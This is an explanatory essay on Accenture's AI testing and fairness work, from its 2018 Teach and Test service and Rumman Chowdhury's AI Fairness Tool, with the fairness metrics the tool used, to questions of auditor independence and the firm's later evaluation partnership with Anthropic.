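In *Intelligent Enterprise Unleashed*, the 2018 edition of its yearly Technology Vision forecast, Accenture told businesses to "raise" their AI systems as parents raise children. It called the idea "Citizen AI" and took three milestones from human development: people learn how to learn, then explain their thoughts and actions, and eventually accept responsibility for their decisions.

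Accenture's advice on the first milestone resembles the Teach stage. Accenture told companies to choose training data carefully, and cited University of Virginia researchers whose AI, trained on a widely used set of photographs, labelled a man standing next to a stove as a woman. It also recommended recording which data each model was trained on. With such a record, a company that discovers a faulty batch of résumés can find every model that used it.

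Accenture reported that 88% of the executives it surveyed thought employees and customers should understand the general principles behind AI decisions. When Durg and Escrig presented Teach and Test, they cited a 72% figure on transparency from the same forecast.

The comparison with children is helpful up to a point. Neither parents nor the developers of a learned model can write out the behaviour they want as a list of instructions, so both depend on good examples and have to keep checking. The comparison fails at the third milestone, because children grow up and become answerable for what they do, whereas a model never does, however accurate it becomes. A model can't pay damages or lose a licence. If an automated mortgage lender turns away a qualified buyer, one of Accenture's own examples, only the company behind it can reopen her application or compensate her. Responsibility also stays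 with the company in Accenture's best illustration of it, Audi's promise to accept liability for accidents in its 2019 A8 while the automated traffic-jam system was in use.

The family comparison also doesn't help companies divide liability, because a corporate AI system tends to have more suppliers than a child has parents. Accenture trained the financial company's virtual agent, for example, and the client used it to serve customers. Accenture advised companies to think carefully about how to divide liability, and they need a contract to do so.

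### Two teams

The executives who spoke for Teach and Test at its launch ran technology services and testing. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist and social scientist, led responsible AI in another unit, Accenture Applied Intelligence, according to Axios' *New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair*. She started in January 2017 as the first person in the role. In *5 Q's for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture*, she recalled that "nobody knew what it actually meant". She spent the first year raising awareness and the second turning principles into action. Her mandate was also to build products and "create a business out of it".

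Accenture linked Teach and Test to responsible AI in an undated opinion piece with no named author in Employee Benefit News, which first ran in Information Management. Accenture argued there that a responsible AI approach "involves building a rigorous Teach and Test approach to systems development". It thus presented responsible AI as the aim and Teach and Test as one of the means. This doesn't show whether the testers and Chowdhury's team shared any staff or software.

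Chowdhury's team had a different user in mind, the business leader. Accenture told NIST that the team started work at the beginning of 2018, about when Teach and Test went on sale, because business leaders lacked the tools to understand algorithms and so couldn't take part in decisions about fairness. These leaders could decide what "unbiased" should mean, a decision that a testing department needed but didn't have.

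### The AI Fairness Tool

Chowdhury first showed the AI Fairness Tool publicly in London in June 2018. She had developed it with help from a study group of researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. That August, she and three colleagues explained it in *A Framework for Translating Academic Research to Application*, a paper that Accenture later attached to its NIST submission. Their contribution was to choose methods that an ordinary company's data scientists could understand and run. They wrote that the statistics themselves were not new.

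The idea of unfairness behind the tool came from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employment practice can be discriminatory even if nobody intended it to be. A court asks whether the practice has a disparate impact on a protected group, whether the business needs it, and whether the employer has a reasonable alternative. The tool dealt only with disparate impact, so a company still had to answer the other two questions itself.

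The user began by choosing a sensitive variable, such as gender, and the tool calculated how much each other variable revealed about it. The measure is called mutual information:

MI(X; Y) = sum over all pairs of p(x, y) × log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of people with a particular pair of values, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares with each value separately. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are women and half of all applicants work part-time. If gender and working hours are unrelated, a quarter of the applicants (0.5 × 0.5) will be women who work part-time. Every logarithm is then zero, so the mutual information is zero. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men work part-time, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. Even if the bank deleted the gender column, a model could still use working hours to guess gender correctly four times in five.

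Mutual information only measures a relationship between variables, although Insurance Journal reported that it "essentially eliminates the bias". To reduce the bias, the tool altered the other variables so that they revealed less about the sensitive one. The user chose how much to alter them and could see the effect on the model's accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues advised against removing the relationship entirely, because the model might become much less accurate.

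The tool also compared error rates between groups and could equalise them by giving each group its own cut-off score. For a bank, a false positive is a person who gets a loan and doesn't repay it. The user could set the same false positive rate for men and women and see what this would cost the bank.

Chowdhury acknowledged the tool's limits, telling Axios that she didn't want people to think they could "push a button and fix for fairness". The tool worked best on models that sort cases into classes. In early trials, correcting for several sensitive variables at once harmed the predictions too much, so the user had to pick one. A bank, for example, would have had to choose between correcting for gender and correcting for age.

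Chowdhury and colleagues also considered counterfactual fairness, which means that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. They left it out because a team would need to map everything that group membership affects, such as schooling or salary, and few companies have people who can do this. The name-swapping test from the previous section takes much less work, but it changes only the name.

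Chowdhury expected users to face a choice between accuracy and fairness, and designed the display to start a conversation about it. Yet on a set of German credit records that researchers often use, equalising the share of wrong answers between groups raised overall accuracy. Her team called this "a welcome but unexpected result" and planned to investigate. At least one group's original cut-off was probably not the most accurate one for those records, because otherwise moving the cut-offs could not have improved accuracy, so another client could not count on the same gain.

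### Which rates should be equal?

Insurance Journal used the term "predictive parity" for equal false positive and false negative rates. Researchers usually call this equalised odds, a term Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in 2016. They use "predictive parity" to mean that the same share of the people a model accepts from each group turn out to be qualified. Chowdhury herself told New that her tool created predictive parity by equalising false positive rates, so the confusion didn't start with the press. In their paper, she and her colleagues defined the term in the usual way but later also applied it to false positive rates.

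The choice of measure changes the verdict on the invented hiring model from earlier:

| Measure | Usual name if equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unqualified people accepted | Predictive equality, or "equal leniency" | 10% | 10% |
| Share of qualified people accepted | Equal opportunity | 90% | 40% |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | Predictive parity | 90% | 80% |

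Equalised odds requires both of the first two rows to match, and the model fails that test. It also fails predictive parity, by ten percentage points. Its false positive rates match, however, so a user who checked only those would have found nothing to correct.

Chowdhury and colleagues thought the false positive rate was often the better measure. They noted that companies frequently can't measure the true negative rate, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. This is a poor argument for the false positive rate, which is one minus the true negative rate, so a bank that can't measure one can't measure the other. It can still measure predictive parity in the usual sense, which depends only on the people who got loans.

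A client can't simply ask for all of these at once. The paper includes a formula from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In this formula, p is the share of the group that is qualified, PPV is the share of accepted people who are qualified, and FNR is the share of qualified people the model rejects. For group A, half of whom are qualified, the false positive rate is 1 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 10%. In a group where only a fifth are qualified, the same PPV and FNR would give a false positive rate of 2.5%. Two groups with different shares of qualified people therefore can't have the same PPV, FNR and false positive rate unless the model is perfect or useless.

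Chowdhury thought the company's leaders should choose, guided by the company's stated values. She told New that these were "pretty heavy decisions to be made by an engineer".

### Should the builder do the testing?

In its NIST submission, Accenture warned against turning assessments into "a checklist for ethics or fairness" or using them to certify that a technology is fair. That warning is in tension with the promise of "right decisions" that Accenture had used to sell its testing service. The two positions are compatible if testers supply the measurements and somebody else decides what is acceptable, though the client still has to decide who should do the measuring.

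A firm like Accenture can advise a company to adopt AI, and it can also train and test the system, as Accenture did for its launch clients. A consultant who finds a serious fault in a system his own firm trained has to tell the client that the firm did poor work, and may have to fix the fault at the firm's expense. An outside auditor doesn't have this problem, though one who hopes for repeat business may have a milder version.

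Even honest developers tend to repeat their own assumptions when they test a system they built. For example, a team may train and test a virtual agent with the same paraphrase dictionary, while an outside tester would at least use different sentences.

On the other hand, an outside auditor who sees only the finished model may arrive too late. The auditor might discover that the model rejects too many women, but would struggle to tell whether the labels, the sample or the training run caused the problem. By then the client may have no time to collect better data. Accenture made a similar point to NIST about ethics committees. It recommended bringing in experts from many backgrounds early enough to shape the design, rather than convening a board at the end of product development.

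A sceptical client might say these arguments are compatible because they concern different jobs. Developers need tests throughout the work, and Teach and Test suited that. A regulator or a rejected applicant needs evidence from someone with less stake in the result. A client could pay Accenture to test the system during development, then pay a firm that had no part in the project to check it on fresh data and report to someone other than the project's manager.

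Chowdhury told New that most companies don't make their own AI, and that she wanted to help them understand possible bias in systems they had outsourced. These companies depend on their suppliers for much of what they know about the systems, including where the training data came from.

### What came later

Accenture continued its fairness work for at least two years. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a tool that grew out of a research hackathon with the Turing Institute and was piloted with Allied Irish Banks. This was probably the AI Fairness Tool or a later version of it, although the paper doesn't use that name.

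Teach and Test is harder to trace. Accenture still had the product page online in November 2025, but it may have stopped selling the product long before then.

By then it was selling AI testing in another form. In August 2024, Accenture (2024) announced a responsible AI platform with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The platform had five offerings:

- governance and principles
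- risk assessment
- testing and risk mitigation
- monitoring and compliance support
- wider effects on the company, including its workforce, privacy and security

In 2018, Accenture included bias and explanations among the things testers should check, but by 2024 it treated testing as one part of its responsible AI work. The later arrangement makes more sense because a client can decide what it wants from a system before anyone tests for it. Arnab Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, said the firm planned to offer "generative AI testing" along with help on governance and regulation. He still held that post in December 2025, according to *Accenture exec gets real on transformation* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

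Accenture then bought Faculty, a British AI company founded in 2014 that had experience of testing the most advanced models. It completed the purchase on 16 March 2026 (Accenture, 2026). More than 400 people joined Accenture, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer. Faculty's services included AI safety, and The Stack (2026) reported that it had done red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can go wrong) for OpenAI.

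Neither the Amazon nor the Faculty announcement mentions Teach and Test. Faculty also built its expertise outside Accenture, so there is little reason to think its methods come from the 2018 service.

*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) raised the question of independence again, on a larger scale. In it, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that Faculty would lead a team to evaluate and red-team its models and test their safeguards. The evaluators are to work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They can question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They can also observe models during training, which would largely solve the problem of auditors arriving too late.

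Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI model evaluation over five years. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. The arrangement doesn't solve the problem of who pays for evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

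Accenture has another interest in the result. In March, Accenture (2026) had promoted Cyber.AI, a security product that uses Claude, and said the product was already protecting 1,600 of its own applications. Accenture didn't build Claude, but a damning report on the model could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.
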